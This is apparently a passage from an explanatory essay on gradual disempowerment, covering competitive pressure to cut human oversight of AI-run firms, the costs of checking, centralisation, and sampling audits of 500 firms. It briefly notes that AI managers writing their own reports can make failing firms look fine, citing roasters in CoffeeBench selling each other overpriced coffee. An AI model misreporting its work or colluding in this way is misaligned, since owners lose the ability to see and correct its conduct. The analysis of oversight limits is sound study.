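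Competition would push firms to give AI systems more control. As the systems get better at making decisions, companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't, and investors put their money into the firms that grow fastest. Firms and workers also stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the shift harder to reverse later. Each step can make sense for the firm that takes it, even if people end up with less control than they want.

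The argument is partly about AI systems that make better decisions than people, but cost alone can create similar pressure. Suppose two lamp shops have the same $6,000 AI manager, and one owner spends $12,000 worth of time a year checking its work. If the checks don't improve its decisions, the other shop's unit cost is about 15% lower under the break-even formula.

Checking is worthwhile if it prevents enough damage. Suppose it cuts the chance of a mistake that destroys the business from 3% a month to 1%. For a shop that costs $5,000 to start, this saves about $1,200 a year, far less than the cost of the checks. For a restaurant that costs $200,000 to open, it saves about $48,000. The pressure to drop oversight is therefore strongest in businesses that are cheap to replace. Owners may also leave harm to customers and suppliers out of the calculation, which would make it easier for less scrupulous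 agents to spread, as Hendrycks expects them to.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic power. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Merely competent AI management of shops would not be enough to cause absolute disempowerment, which would also require AI systems to replace human work much more widely and to spend money in ways that no longer served their owners.

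### Owners can still dismiss the AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people would still own the firms. Competition gives an owner a reason to let AI make money without supervision, but not to let it keep the money. If human work lost its value, income would go to the owners of capital, so the likely danger is a few people becoming extremely powerful rather than everyone losing power.

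Shareholders would also keep the power to replace the directors, who could replace the AI. Most people who own shares in large companies already know very little about how those companies operate but still receive dividends. An owner can see from a bank balance that a manager is losing money without understanding the manager's decisions.

The notes also argue that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that reliably act in people's interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In a firm, the AI system would be compared with the existing manager, who may be weak. Because the change would be gradual, people could study and correct problems as they appeared, with help from AI.

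The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Owners who let their AI systems act freely will outcompete owners who insist on directing theirs. A person whose job is to approve decisions may know that they can't judge those decisions well, and that objecting will slow the firm down and could get them fired. Others may agree to act as a front for an AI system. Governments could require real oversight, but they would worry about losing business to countries that didn't.

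Kulveit and colleagues add that firms that profit from delegation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. As problems become more visible, they could therefore also become harder to correct.

The objection about ownership is stronger than the reply when the AI is merely competent, because a capable owner can still review and understand its decisions, and can replace it with a person if necessary. But owners notice missing profits much sooner than harm to other people, so they are more likely to keep control over whether a firm makes money than over how.

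### Decisions move towards the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain who might gain control as AI spreads. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of two cafés, each decide how much effort to put into the business. Whoever owns a café has a stronger position in any later dispute over how to divide the profits, and so has more reason to put effort into it.

As long as only the local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, it is best for that manager to own the café. Once AI has given headquarters the same knowledge, central ownership is certain to produce more value if

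λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ measures how much more a manager's effort achieves when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that remains when the manager works alone. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Central ownership can still be better below this level, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

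The model predicts larger firms and less independence for local managers. People would still have control, because someone would still own the headquarters, but fewer people would have it, and each would be responsible for more decisions than they could follow. If thousands of separate shops rented the same AI manager, its developer could also gain some of this central power, because it could change how all of them were run.

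*A brief history of the automated corporation*, cited earlier as *Looking back from 2041*, describes an imagined future in which nearly all countries still require human boards, but board members leave much or all of their work to AI. In that future, AI essentially runs most new companies, though only a tiny fraction of companies have no human control even in theory.

In this fictional scenario, the automated firms cause less harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced. But some buy unscrupulous AI services from small suppliers. These suppliers go bankrupt when they are caught, but by then they have made their owners enough money to justify the risk. The scenario shows how people could keep every legal position in a firm while supervising almost nothing.

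### Five hundred firms, ten minutes each

Suppose an investor owns 500 small AI-run firms and spends ten minutes a month on each. This takes about 83 hours a month, roughly a half-time job. If each firm's AI manager makes 40 decisions a day, it makes about 1,200 a month. If a proper check takes one minute, the investor can check ten of those decisions, or fewer than 1%.

| Problem | Chance that the checks include an example |
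|---|---|
| One bad decision at one firm | 0.8% |
| One bad decision a month at one firm, for a year | 10% |
| A fault in 1 of every 10,000 decisions at all 500 firms, in one month | 39% |
| A fault in 1 of every 1,000 decisions at all 500 firms, in one month | 99% |

The checks would almost never catch an isolated mistake, but they work well for common faults. All the firms use the same AI, so the investor can learn a lot about how it behaves from 5,000 checks a month. The investor could then correct the instructions for every firm on the same day, which no owner of 500 human-run shops could do.

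But the investor may not recognise a fault in one minute. Each warning that Luna, the gift shop's AI manager, gave its late employee might have looked reasonable on its own. Only someone who compared the whole record with the shop's attendance policy could see the problem.

The investor could instead spend 100 minutes a month on each of the 50 firms that look most worrying, but whether this works depends on how the investor chooses them. If the AI managers write the reports, the worst firms may look fine, as the roasters in CoffeeBench did after they sold each other overpriced coffee. Bank records, customer complaints and unannounced audits are safer guides because the managers don't write them.

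The law could make directors give each firm more attention by limiting how many firms one person can direct. In India, the limit is 20 companies. Under that limit, these 500 firms would need 25 directors. If each director worked the same 83 hours a month, every firm would get more than four hours a month. At $60 an hour, the 24 extra directors would cost about $2,900 a year per firm. A firm that made $5,000 a year would lose more than half its profit, and its owner would have a strong reason to register it elsewhere.
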